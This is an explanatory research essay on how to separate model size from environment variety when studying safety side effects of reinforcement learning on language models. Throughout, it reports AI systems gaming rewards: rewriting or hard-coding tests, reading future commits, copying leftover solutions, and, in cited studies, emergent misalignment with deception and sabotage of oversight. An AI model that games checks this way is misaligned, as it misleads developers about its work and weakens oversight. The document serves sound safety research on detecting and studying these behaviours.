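# Separating model scale from environment diversity in experiments on the safety effects of reinforcement learning

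## Why a safety effect of reinforcement learning is hard to attribute

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring what it does and making the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies that build large language models first pretrain a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and finally use RL, letting the model attempt tasks and rewarding some of its outputs more than others. This last stage, RL post-training, supplies much of current models' skill in mathematics, programming and long multi-step work. However, models sometimes learn to cheat the scoring, and in some experiments they have also started to behave badly in situations very different from the training tasks.

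Outside researchers mostly study small reinforcement learning runs, but the side effects matter most in large ones. A large run uses a bigger model, more varied training tasks and more kinds of reward. If a side effect appears only in the large run, any of these differences could be the cause, and studying that run alone will not show which.

### How a model learns from reward

An environment is the setting in which the model practises: its tools, its files or simulated software, its rules, and the checker that scores the result. Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at AI laboratories and environment-building startups for the research group Epoch AI. One typical case they give is a code repository with a failing test suite, where the checker reruns the tests after the model's edits. Another is a copy of a spreadsheet program, where the checker compares the finished table with a reference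 solution.

A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The model attempts the same task several times, and each complete attempt is a rollout. The checker gives rollout *i* a reward R_i, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average:

A_i = R_i − mean(R)

Suppose four rollouts score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. The update makes the words in the successful rollout more probable and those in the failures less probable, with a cap on how far one step can go. Training then moves on to other tasks. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a batch size of 8,192, with 16 rollouts per sample.

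If all the rollouts in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task, so several people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted tasks on which a model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Likewise, training cannot reinforce a trick that the model never tries. But if a trick works once in a group where every honest attempt failed, it receives all of the positive advantage.

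Many runs add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The model then maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is (usually) the model as it stood before RL, and β sets the price of moving away from it. With β at zero the model can drift as far as the reward pulls it. DeepSeek found that different domains benefit from different strengths of penalty, and that mathematics can do better with a weak one or none. So a laboratory that adds a new domain to its training may well change the penalty too, which is a small first instance of the trouble this kind of research runs into.

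### Cheating the score, and what may follow from it

The checker produces a proxy reward, a number that can diverge from the true reward, which is what the developer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this divergence to how every reward source, whether a model of human preferences, an AI judge or a program that runs tests, compresses a complicated aim into a simple signal. The paper connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

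*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces about the simplest coding environment in which reward hacking can be observed. The model receives some numbers and a target, such as 3, 5 and 7 with a target of 22, and must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. One file contains the problem and a blank for the answer, and a second contains the test. The model can solve the problem by answering 3 × 5 + 7. It can also cheat by rewriting the test so that it always passes, or by changing the target to 15 and answering 3 + 5 + 7. The proxy reward is 1 whenever the test passes. The true reward, which the model never receives in training, is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem. A rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is a reward hack.

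Such hacks also occur outside toy settings. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and mentioned models that look up the solution or read a repository's future commits. To prevent the second hack, NVIDIA's engineers physically deleted the future commits from the repositories that their software-engineering model trained on, and blocked the commands that could fetch them back.

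Reward hacking wastes training and produces bad code, but the larger worry is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to broad harmful behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. They also produced broad misalignment with RL, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in narrow fields such as health or law. Reward hacking on real coding tasks did not cause broad misalignment in their work, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. Whether RL makes models misaligned is therefore several questions, and measuring the rate of reward hacking does not show what other behaviour it leads to.

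A model in a small experiment may never find a hack, which leaves nothing to study. Experimenters get round this by telling the model about the hack, either in the prompt or through synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which teaches a model facts by training it on generated documents that state them. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, generated roughly 70,000 such documents, including invented news articles, research papers and blog posts, that described three ways to fool a Python test suite. Their models then named those hacks in 25–30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, against 0–7% for models not trained on the documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how firmly such facts take hold, found that keeping the documents consistent with one another and restating the fact plainly matter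 much more than making the documents realistic. SDF lets the model know of the hack without any hint in the training prompt, but it may also be another difference between a small run and a laboratory's run.

### Everything changes at once

A typical academic run is smaller than a production run, in which a laboratory trains a model for release. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size). Training lasted 500 steps on 1,461 competitive programming problems, and the reward combined the test outcome with a formatting score. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained a model of 4 billion parameters with about 20 GPU hours of RL.

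For DeepSeek-V3.2, by contrast, the developers generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts, and post-training cost more than a tenth as much as pretraining. They rewarded correct outcomes and consistent language, penalized length, and on general tasks had a model grade each answer against a rubric written for that prompt. RL also started from a model already trained on the outputs of specialist models. DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore differs from the academic runs in parameter count, RL compute, the number and kind of environments, reward sources and earlier training.

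Two possible causes are confounded when they vary together, so that researchers cannot tell from the data which of them produced the effect. In an invented example, a company trains a 200-billion-parameter model on 500 environments and finds that 12% of the model's answers to a set of test questions are misaligned. A university group trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 5 environments and finds 1%.

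| | 5 environments | 500 environments |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1% | not run |
| 200 billion parameters | not run | 12% |

The small model had a rate of 1% on 5 environments, and the large model had a rate of 12% on 500. If model size alone caused the difference, the small model would still show 1% on 500 environments, and the large model would show 12% on 5. If environment variety alone caused it, those two values would be swapped. If the effect requires both, each of these untested combinations would show 1%. This last case is an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The rate, in percent, can be written as a + b·S + c·V + d·S·V, where S is 1 for the large model, V is 1 for the large environment mix, and each is otherwise 0. The two runs establish that a = 1 and b + c + d = 11. The second equation has three unknowns, and all three explanations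 satisfy it.

If both groups repeat their runs ten times, they will know the 11-point difference more precisely but learn nothing new about how much of it comes from model scale and how much from environment diversity. Adding a third group with 30 billion parameters and 50 environments would help a little, but the larger models would still be the ones trained in more environments.

Comparing small and large models from one developer usually does not isolate the effect of size, because developers have sensible engineering reasons to train them differently. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. Four of them share one pretraining corpus and recipe, which makes the comparison unusually clean, but post-training is "where our recipes differ most across model sizes", because the developers fitted the recipe to what each model could do. For the largest,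 they trained five separate RL specialists, in areas such as search and tool use, and merged them. On the smallest, the mathematics recipe made the model's outputs collapse into too little variety, so they alternated mathematics and coding instead. Post-training also differs by size in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The model with 120 billion parameters went through RL on checkable tasks, RL from human feedback and a stage of learning from specialist teachers, while the one with 30 billion got a single round of supervised fine-tuning and RL on checkable tasks. If the larger model were found to be less honest than the smaller one, the difference could come from the recipe, the size or both.

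Changing the variety of environments also changes other parts of training. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, each domain's share of a training batch shrank as the number of environments grew, so NVIDIA changed its training method and trained more than ten specialist teachers to restore the signal. Using very few environments has side effects too. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports stable gains from training on 21 environments together, but severe regressions on other benchmarks from training on only one. A narrow academic run may therefore show damage that comes from its narrowness and would not occur in a production run. Added environments can also be faulty. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training on 147 environments and reports problems, including reward hacking, with nearly all the open ones. A larger mix can contain more exploitable flaws, or fewer if someone has patched them, and either difference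 would be confounded with variety.

Earlier training is probably the easiest of these factors to overlook. Khalifa and colleagues applied RL directly to eight off-the-shelf models on their number puzzles, and only two learned to hack. They then took models that had not hacked and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, roughly 1.2% of which happened to contain hacks. After the same RL, one 7-billion-parameter model hacked in over 96% of cases, although its size and RL environment had not changed. A comparison of two laboratories' models that ignored their earlier training could wrongly attribute such a difference to model size or the RL environment.

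### Changing one thing at a time

An experimenter can fill in the empty cells by changing only the environments and keeping the model, its earlier training and the amount of RL fixed. This takes care, because adding tasks, environments or rollouts easily adds to the others. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the three separately. If variety turns out to be the cause, outside researchers can reproduce the effect on models they can afford by building more environments. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain report, a thousand commercial-quality tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million, which is expensive for a university but possible. Golechha and colleagues suspect that too little variety limits their own study, which tried to reproduce an Anthropic result with open models and found misalignment only inconsistently. With three hacks to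 learn, a model can memorize each one, while a much larger variety might push it towards reward-seeking, a general tendency to pursue whatever is scored. They have not tested this. They also list larger models and unknown features of Anthropic's private training methods as rival explanations, so the confounding in the invented table also occurs in a real case.

Changing only the model tests whether an effect depends on model size. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) kept its medical questions and weak AI grader the same, and repeated a result from a 7-billion-parameter model with models of 14 and 32 billion. The share of the weak grader's newly credited rubric points that a reference panel of graders rejected grew during training, at a comparable rate at each size. This suggests that the hacking was not limited to small models, although the larger models also trained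 for fewer steps. Other effects do depend on size. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a scale threshold for hacking in its environment. A study that uses only models below such a threshold will miss the effect, so its negative result is no evidence that larger models are free of it. Only the few organizations that can train models above the threshold can then study the effect. Golechha and colleagues stopped at 120 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power to go past 500 billion.

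The reward can also cause a safety effect. In experiments that varied only the reward, OpenAI trained o3-mini in the same subject areas with either a grader that rewarded accurate answers or one that rewarded inaccurate answers. Misalignment grew under the grader that rewarded inaccuracy. If a side effect disappears when the developer repairs a checker or drops one component of the reward, the developer can fix the problem without using a smaller model or a narrower set of tasks.

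Each of these answers holds only at the settings where the experimenter fixed the other variables. If the effect in the invented table needs both a large model and many environments, a university that takes its small model from 5 environments to 500 finds no change. A company that trains its large model on just 5 environments finds only 1% misaligned answers, the same rate as the small model. Both experiments are careful and correctly reported, but neither detects the effect in the production run, which combines a large model with many environments and gives misaligned answers 12% of the time.

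## What counts as scale and what counts as environment diversity

The invented table above measures scale by parameter count and diversity by the number of environments. In real runs, "scale" can also mean the amount of RL or the model's ability, and two runs with 500 environments each can differ greatly in how varied those environments are. Experimenters need to choose a specific quantity for each term before they can change one and hold the other fixed.

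### Parameters, RL compute and capability

Model scale here means only the parameter count. RL compute is the amount of arithmetic used in the RL stage, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Capability is what the model can do, measured as its success rate on a fixed set of tests. An experimenter can set model scale and RL compute directly but can only measure capability, because it depends on both of them and on many other factors.

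Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide RL compute into three parts:

C_total = C_search + C_learning + C_reward

The compute in a reinforcement learning run goes to generating rollouts, updating the model and scoring the results. A program that checks a final answer uses almost no compute, but a process reward model, a second neural network that grades the steps of the reasoning, uses part of the total. When Wilhelm and Kao trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, the best runs with rule-based rewards used about 72% of their compute for updates, and the best runs with a process reward model used about 44%. So two runs with the same total compute can involve quite different amounts of learning.

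On a fixed compute budget, a larger model gets less training. Compute per token is roughly proportional to parameter count, so a budget that allows 1,000 updates for a model with 4 billion parameters allows about 286 for one with 14 billion (assuming equally long rollouts). If the larger model hacks less, the reason may be that it was trained less. Giving both models 1,000 updates removes that explanation, but the larger model then uses 3.5 times the compute. It probably also learns more from each update, since *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models learn more per sample, with gains that shrink as size increases. For questions about reward hacking, giving both models the same number of updates and rollouts seems the better default, because each then has the same number of chances to come across a hack.

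These training settings can change the result even when the model stays the same. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) covers 325 RL runs on coding problems with a built-in loophole, using models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. It defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. From the same starting model, the onset moved when the number of rollouts per problem, the learning rate or the order of the problems changed. More rollouts per problem can make hacking start earlier, perhaps because a larger group is more likely to contain a hack. If the model tries a hack in 1% of its attempts, the probability of at least one hack is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%, in a group of 16 rollouts and about 47% in a group of 64. Researchers who gave their larger model bigger groups could mistake the earlier onset for an effect of model size.

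Models with the same parameter count can exploit a benchmark's scoring at very different rates. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL, starting from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, cites a benchmark on which V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The RL for R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU hours, which *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts at only 3.75% of the pretraining compute. The survey treats the comparison as suggestive evidence from one model family. V3 also had post-training, so the amount of RL is not the only difference between the models.

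Capability can vary even when parameters and RL compute are both fixed. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, by Bowei He, Yankai Chen and colleagues, compares two RL runs on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with the same number of tokens and FLOPs. The runs differed only in how they divided the budget among tasks, environments, repeated attempts and denser rewards, and their success rates ended up 14 percentage points apart. If a hack takes a certain skill, such as editing a test file without breaking it, one of these models might manage it and the other might not, and the parameter count would not predict which.

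### Tasks, environments and rollouts

Bowei He and colleagues count training data along three axes to explain gaps like this one. D_E is the number of distinct environments, D_T is the number of distinct tasks after near-duplicates are removed, and D_τ is the average number of rollouts per cell, the paper's term for a pairing of a task with an environment. In software engineering, for example, a code repository with its tools and test runner is one environment, and each bug report to resolve in it is a separate task.

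A new environment normally comes with its own tasks, so the first two axes would increase together. The researchers avoided this by writing each task in an abstract form that they could attach to any compatible environment. This let them change the environments while keeping the same 10,240 tasks. On average, a task fitted 41 environments in mathematics with coding tools, but only 9 in web browsing.

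They also needed a rule for when two environments are different. Their structural signature is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a description of the environment, and it covers four things:

- the tools the model can call, and the types of their arguments
- the schema of the state, meaning the kinds of data the environment stores
- what each call does to that state and what the model sees in return
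- the interface of the checker

Two environments with the same signature count as one. A Python tool that keeps variables between calls has a different signature from one that doesn't, because the model has to work differently with each. A new mathematics problem or random seed leaves the signature unchanged. For mathematics and coding, the generators produced 2,048 environments with only 256 distinct signatures, so counting generated environments could overstate diversity eightfold.

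### What the matched sweeps measured

The main experiments trained Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics with a Python tool. To isolate the effect of environments, the researchers raised their number in steps from 8 to 256, with each collection containing the smaller ones. Every run had the same 256,000 cells, 8 rollouts per cell and 1,000 updates, and the total compute varied by only about 2% either way. They repeated each run with three random seeds. A second sweep varied the number of tasks with the same controls, and a third varied the number of rollouts, which unavoidably used more tokens. To each sweep they fitted a power law:

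L(D) = K · D^(−α) + L_∞

Here L is −log of the success rate on held-out tasks, D is the quantity being varied, K is a constant, and L_∞ is the loss that would remain however large D became. The exponent α measures how fast the rest of the loss, the reducible loss, shrinks as D grows. For the 8-billion-parameter model, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for rollouts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removes about 25% of the reducible loss (1 − 2^(−0.41)), while doubling the tasks removes about 16% and doubling the rollouts about 7%.

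More environments might help only because they provide more separate instances to train on. To test this, the researchers ran a placebo sweep, in which they kept the signature fixed and raised only the number of random seeds, again from 8 to 256. The exponent was 0.07, about a sixth of the value for structurally different environments. The same control would suit a safety study. If misaligned behaviour increased with structurally new environments but not with reseeded copies of old ones, structural variety would be a much more credible cause.

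The paper treats mathematics with a Python tool as a single world, so all 256 mathematics environments are structural variants of one setting. In other domains, the researchers could also vary the world, meaning the repository, app or website. For software engineering, they kept the total at 64 environments. A model trained on 64 variants of one repository solved 18.0% of tasks in repositories it had never seen, while a model trained on 8 variants each of 8 repositories solved 26.1%. Reporting only the total of 64 would hide this difference.

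| Level of variation | What changes | Example in software engineering | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Seed or starting state | A new bug report in the same repository | 0.07 |
| Structure | Tools, state schema, responses or checker | The same repository with a different test runner | 0.28 (0.41 in mathematics with a Python tool) |
| World | The underlying repository, app or site | A different repository | 0.44 |

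The exponent for worlds rests on thin data, since the researchers had at most 11 repositories to vary.

The mathematics sweeps covered three model sizes, so they also provide evidence on how size affects the gain from variety. If size and variety interact, the exponent for environments should change with model size. It was 0.38 at 4 billion parameters, 0.41 at 8 billion and 0.43 at 14 billion. The confidence intervals for the smallest and largest models overlap, so larger models may gain slightly more from variety or the rise may be noise. The interaction between environments and tasks was clearer, as adding tasks brought almost no gain when there were few environments. An experiment that adds thousands of tasks to a handful of environments therefore barely tests variety.

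All of these exponents measure task success, not safety, and the paper notes that two agents with similar success rates may differ in safety. The exponent for reward hacking could be larger, smaller or of the opposite sign, because practice in many environments might teach a model to do tasks properly or to look for loopholes everywhere. Safety researchers can reuse the matched design and the placebo, but they would have to measure the exponents for safety themselves.

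### The harness as a further axis

Researchers also disagree about where the environment ends. The survey *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts everything outside the agent as environment, including users and other agents. It distinguishes variety of tasks from variety of environments and lists complexity, interactivity and realism as further dimensions along which developers scale up training.

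The harness is one part that can vary separately. It is the software that runs the agent by giving the model its instructions, passing on its tool calls and managing its memory of earlier steps. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, split it into five components: system prompt, tool interface, format of observations, context management and workflow. Three versions of each give 3^5 = 243 possible harnesses. They trained on 18 of these, chosen so that, for any two components, every combination of versions appeared equally often. On one benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 52.8% of tasks in harnesses it had not seen, against 37.3% after training in a single harness. Training on the 18 harnesses also gave better results than training on all 243 with the same budget, even though the full set included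 the harnesses used for testing. More variety was therefore worse here, at least when it meant less practice with each harness. These results again concern task success.

The harness overlaps with the structural signature. Changing the schema of the agent's tools creates a new environment under the signature and a new harness under Bai and colleagues' definition. Two experimenters could therefore make the same change and report it as different kinds of diversity. Experimenters who vary environments should report whether the harness changed with them.

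### Why size and variety rise together

Suppose a developer has a compute budget C and wants the highest success rate. Parameters, environments, tasks and rollouts all bring diminishing returns, so the developer should buy more of each until one more unit of spending would bring the same gain everywhere. In the notation of the power law, this means

α_i · K_i · D_i^(−α_i − 1) = λ · c_i

for every quantity i. The left side is the gain from one more unit, c_i is its price, and λ is the gain per unit of spending. A larger budget lowers λ. The left side can only fall if D_i rises, so every D_i rises, including the parameter count. A developer who spends sensibly will enlarge the model and the environment collection together.

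Bowei He and colleagues report that the best number of environments grows with compute C as C^0.34, and the best number of parameters N as C^0.26. With 100 times the compute, this recipe calls for 100^0.34 ≈ 4.8 times the environments and 100^0.26 ≈ 3.3 times the parameters. The direction of growth is better supported than these exponents. The paper assumes that total compute is a sum of terms, each proportional to one quantity, so at least one quantity would have to grow as fast as C to use the whole budget, but all four of its exponents are below 0.35. The exponents are probably best read as a summary of the settings that did well in the paper's own searches. However, the statistical problem arises whenever both exponents are positive, whatever their exact values.

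To see the problem, let y be the percentage of misaligned answers, and suppose that

y = β_0 + β_N · log N + β_E · log D_E

with logarithms to base 10. Along the recipe, log N is a constant plus 0.26 · log C, and log D_E is a constant plus 0.34 · log C. Substituting gives

y = constant + (0.26 · β_N + 0.34 · β_E) · log C

Suppose that misalignment rises by 2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. From the data, we can then conclude only that 0.26 · β_N + 0.34 · β_E = 2. Model size could be the only cause (β_N = 7.7, β_E = 0), or environment diversity could be (β_N = 0, β_E = 5.9). Larger models could even be safer, with environment diversity doing enough harm to outweigh the benefit (β_N = −5, β_E = 9.7). All three explanations fit every run on the recipe equally well.

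Developers do not follow one recipe exactly, and this variation makes it slightly easier to separate the effects of scale and environment diversity. But if the correlation between log N and log D_E is 0.95, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 1/(1 − 0.95²), or about 10, times what it would be with no correlation. A regression would then need roughly ten times as many runs for the same precision, and few laboratories train models at the largest scales. The departures from the recipe are also not random, because developers make some of them to fix problems that could themselves affect safety, such as the collapse in K2-Horizon's smallest model.

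Developers also have little reason to produce the missing combinations. In a test with a 14-billion-parameter model, the balanced recipe reached a success rate of 51.3%, compared with 42.9% when nearly the whole budget went to repeated rollouts. A company that trained a large model on very few environments would probably get a worse product, so safety researchers will mostly have to do such runs themselves.

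### What a count of environments leaves out

Two collections of environments can match in tasks, structures and worlds and still give a model very different opportunities to cheat, partly because the share of hackable environments varies. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, searched for incorrect patches that still pass the tests and found them for 28.5% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software-engineering problems, and for 25% of 20 tasks from the training collection R2E-Gym. The samples are small, and a result of 5 out of 20 is compatible with a true share from about 11% to 47%.

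A developer can change this share without adding or removing environments. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared a set of environments before and after hardening, which included restricting file access and protecting the evaluation code. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases, while task success hardly changed (83.2% against 82.8%). The comparison used finished models, so it does not show the effect of training in the hardened versions.

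The share and the number of hackable environments can also move in opposite directions. For example, a small collection might have 5 environments, 1 of them hackable, and a larger one might have 500, 10 of them hackable. If total training is the same and is split equally among environments, a model trained on the larger collection sees ten times as many hackable environments but spends only a tenth as many rollouts in them. Any difference in its behaviour could come from the greater variety of environments, the larger number of hackable ones, or the smaller share of training spent in them.

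The share also depends on the model, because a strong model may exploit a checker that a weak model can't. Anthropic noted in its 2026 alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents that reducing reward hacking in RL becomes harder as models advance, and that it was fixing and removing environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. Across most of the models and environments in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), the rate of hacking also rose as the tasks got harder. A collection with harder tasks may therefore produce more hacking than another with the same number of environments and loopholes.

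The variety of hacks is a separate quantity, because many environments can share one hack and one environment can contain several. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that its models retrieved a fix from a repository's history, copied a finished function from a leftover build folder and recovered code from a parallel source directory. These are three hacks if classified by where the solution was found, but one if classified as finding a solution left in the environment. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) sorts the loopholes in a single AI judge into families. Every 10 training steps, the researchers measured how often the judge accepted wrong answers from each family, and they recorded an event once that rate had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two consecutive measurements. Its count of hacks would be greater than one even though the judge is the only source of reward.

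Finally, it matters whether a model can memorize a hack. Deng and colleagues built two loopholes that differ in this respect. In one, the model can write its own version of the function that runs the tests. Much the same few lines work for every problem, so this hack can become a fixed habit. In the other, the prompt shows some example tests and the model can hard-code their answers. The answers are different each time, so the model has to apply a general idea to new details. This seems closer to reward-seeking, although learning it in one kind of coding problem does not prove that it would carry over to other settings.

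An experimenter can check what a learned hack depends on by altering the thing it exploits. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a hint with the answer. The model learned to copy the hint and failed when the researchers removed it or replaced it with a wrong one.

Memorization also depends on repetition, which changes with the number of environments. In the matched sweep of Bowei He and colleagues, each environment got 32,000 visits when there were 8 environments and 1,000 when there were 256. This strengthens the finding on task success, because the models improved despite less practice in each environment. But it would make a drop in reward hacking harder to interpret. A model that hacks less after training in 256 environments may have learned something general from the variety, or it may have visited each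 environment too few times to memorize the hack there. Keeping 32,000 visits per environment with 256 environments would rule out the second explanation, but would take 32 times as much RL compute.

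## Changing the environments while the model stays the same

To test whether environments cause a safety effect, an experimenter can start several training runs from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters) and give each run a different environment mix. The experimenter keeps the algorithm, its settings and the number of updates the same, and runs the same safety tests on every trained model, in settings that none of the mixes included. Because the runs share a model size and earlier training, neither can explain a difference between them. In the regression above, β_N · log N becomes a constant, and β_E is the only slope left to estimate. If size and environment variety interact, though, the estimate holds only for the model tested. RL runs also differ by chance, so each mix needs several runs with different random seeds.

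### Moving the coin

The clearest safety result from this design is several years old and comes from small game-playing agents. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its reward by reaching a coin. The coin is normally at the far right, so in training an agent that has learned to get the coin earns the same reward as one that has learned to run right.

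Koch, Langosco and colleagues (*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels of this kind and tested it on new levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. When the researchers later made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so its goal seems to have been to keep moving right. Researchers now call this goal misgeneralization, which means that in a new situation the agent keeps its abilities but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

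The researchers then trained agents with the coin in a random place 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the time, and tested them all on levels where its place was always random. They separately counted capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, and objective failures, in which it misses the coin and goes on to the end of the level. Objective failures became rarer as the share of random coins rose, and by a rough reading of the graph, 2% was enough to cut them to about a third. Capability failures became somewhat more common, so total reward alone would have understated how much the agent's goal had improved.

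The original training set was already diverse by most measures, with 100,000 different layouts, but the coin was always at the end of the level. Koch and colleagues argue that the failure required this variety in layouts, because an agent trained on only a few tends to memorize sequences of moves and is then too incompetent elsewhere to pursue any goal. Varying the coin's position corrected the agent's goal. An experimenter who varied only the number of layouts could have concluded that diversity does nothing for safety or even reduces it.

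Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the result with a different RL algorithm and 10 random seeds. They varied how far the coin could move, whereas the earlier experiment had varied how often it moved. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. That range seems to have included only three coin positions, since positions were spaced at 10% of the level's length. As a control, they also tested the original agent with an invisible coin. It earned almost the same reward as with a visible one, which suggests that it had hit misplaced coins only by accident.

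The same paper describes a second case, in which an agent on a grid collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. In 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always around, and the agent learned to favour shields. In 200-step test episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time after the monsters were gone, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

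These agents were small networks trained only on their game, and a CoinRun agent took about 30 hours to train on one graphics processor. A more important difference from reward hacking is that the reward in these games was always correct. An agent that runs past a misplaced coin loses the reward, so training on such levels discourages the wrong goal. In a hackable environment, the reward is wrong. Adding clean environments (ones without a loophole) doesn't correct that reward, because a model that hacks wherever it can and does the task as intended elsewhere still earns full reward everywhere. Clean environments should discourage hacking mainly when the model can't tell them from hackable ones and so tries the hack where it doesn't work.

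### Nested collections

For language models, most experiments that vary the environments measure ability. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, wrote 400 small environments by hand, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding a function from its derivative. Each has one program that generates unlimited problems and another that checks the answers. They held out 50 environments for testing and formed collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments from the rest, each containing all the smaller ones. They trained four models, three with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, on each collection with an identical setup. All four models' accuracy in the 50 unseen environments improved consistently as the collection grew. Because every environment can supply unlimited problems, the collections differed only in how many kinds of problem they contained.

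Collections that contain one another in this way are called nested. Nesting helps because, if an experimenter instead draws a fresh set of environments for each size, the result depends heavily on which environments are drawn. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training in a crafting game raised the average score in the other environments by 6.65 points, while training in a simple grid world lowered it by 3.23. For a 3-billion-parameter model, training in the crafting game lowered the average by 0.66 points, the worst result of the five. An experimenter who compared one environment with a fresh set of four might therefore find a large benefit from variety or none at all, depending on which environments were drawn.

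In a nested design, the larger collection can't do better merely because it happens to leave out a bad environment. Suppose that each environment has its own effect on the outcome, that these effects have variance σ², and that the result of a run is the average over its environments. If a collection of n environments and a larger one of m come from separate draws, luck gives the difference between their results a variance of

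σ² · (1/n + 1/m)

In a nested design, the two averages share n environments, and the variance falls to

σ² · (1/n − 1/m)

For collections of 1 and 4, nesting reduces the variance from 1.25σ² to 0.75σ². For collections of 16 and 256, it removes only about 12% of the variance, which was already small.

Nesting removes the chance differences that come from swapping one set of environments for another, but the choice of the smallest collection still depends on chance. Zeng and colleagues used the same chain of collections for all four models. If their single starting environment was unusually poor, it was poor for every model, so agreement between the models doesn't correct for that. Repeating the experiment with several chains, each built in a different random order, would correct for it.

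A safety experiment would need to change two features of RLVE. The first is its adaptive difficulty. Once a model solves at least 90% of the hardest problems in an environment, the generator adds a harder level. An environment that receives the whole training budget can reach much harder levels than one that shares the budget with 255 others, so the collections may differ in difficulty as well as variety. Adaptive difficulty is sensible for teaching skills, but harder tasks tend to bring more hacking, as in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, so a safety experiment should match difficulty across its collections. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for some of its comparisons by choosing problems so that each dataset had the same distribution of success rates.

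The other feature is RLVE's filter, which discards every problem on which all rollouts get the same score and draws others until the batch is full. If a model has learned to hack a problem every time, all its rollouts get full marks and the filter discards the problem. A mix in which half the problems are hackable could then supply very few updates from hackable problems late in training. Experimenters who use such a filter should count the hackable problems that remain after filtering.

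### Dilution

When the total number of training problems is fixed, adding environments leaves fewer problems for those already in the mix. Sancaktar and colleagues compared two ways of dividing 20,000 problems when training an 8-billion-parameter model. One run used them all in a single environment, where the model writes a program that fits some examples. The other used 5,000 there and 5,000 in each of three more environments, where the model predicts a program's output, works out its input, or finds an input that makes a test fail. The mixed run did better on mathematics, which neither run had trained on, but slightly worse on the coding benchmark when the model had only one attempt per problem. It had trained on only a quarter as many program-writing problems, the type most similar to the benchmark, which could explain the small loss.

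In a safety experiment, the same dilution can look like a benefit. Suppose a mix has 20 environments, 10 of them hackable, and training splits 1,000 updates equally among them. The hackable environments receive 500 updates. The experimenter then adds 180 clean environments and trains again from the same checkpoint for 1,000 updates. The 10 hackable environments are now among 200, so they receive only 50 updates. If the model hacks less, the cause could be the added variety or the tenfold cut in updates on hackable environments.

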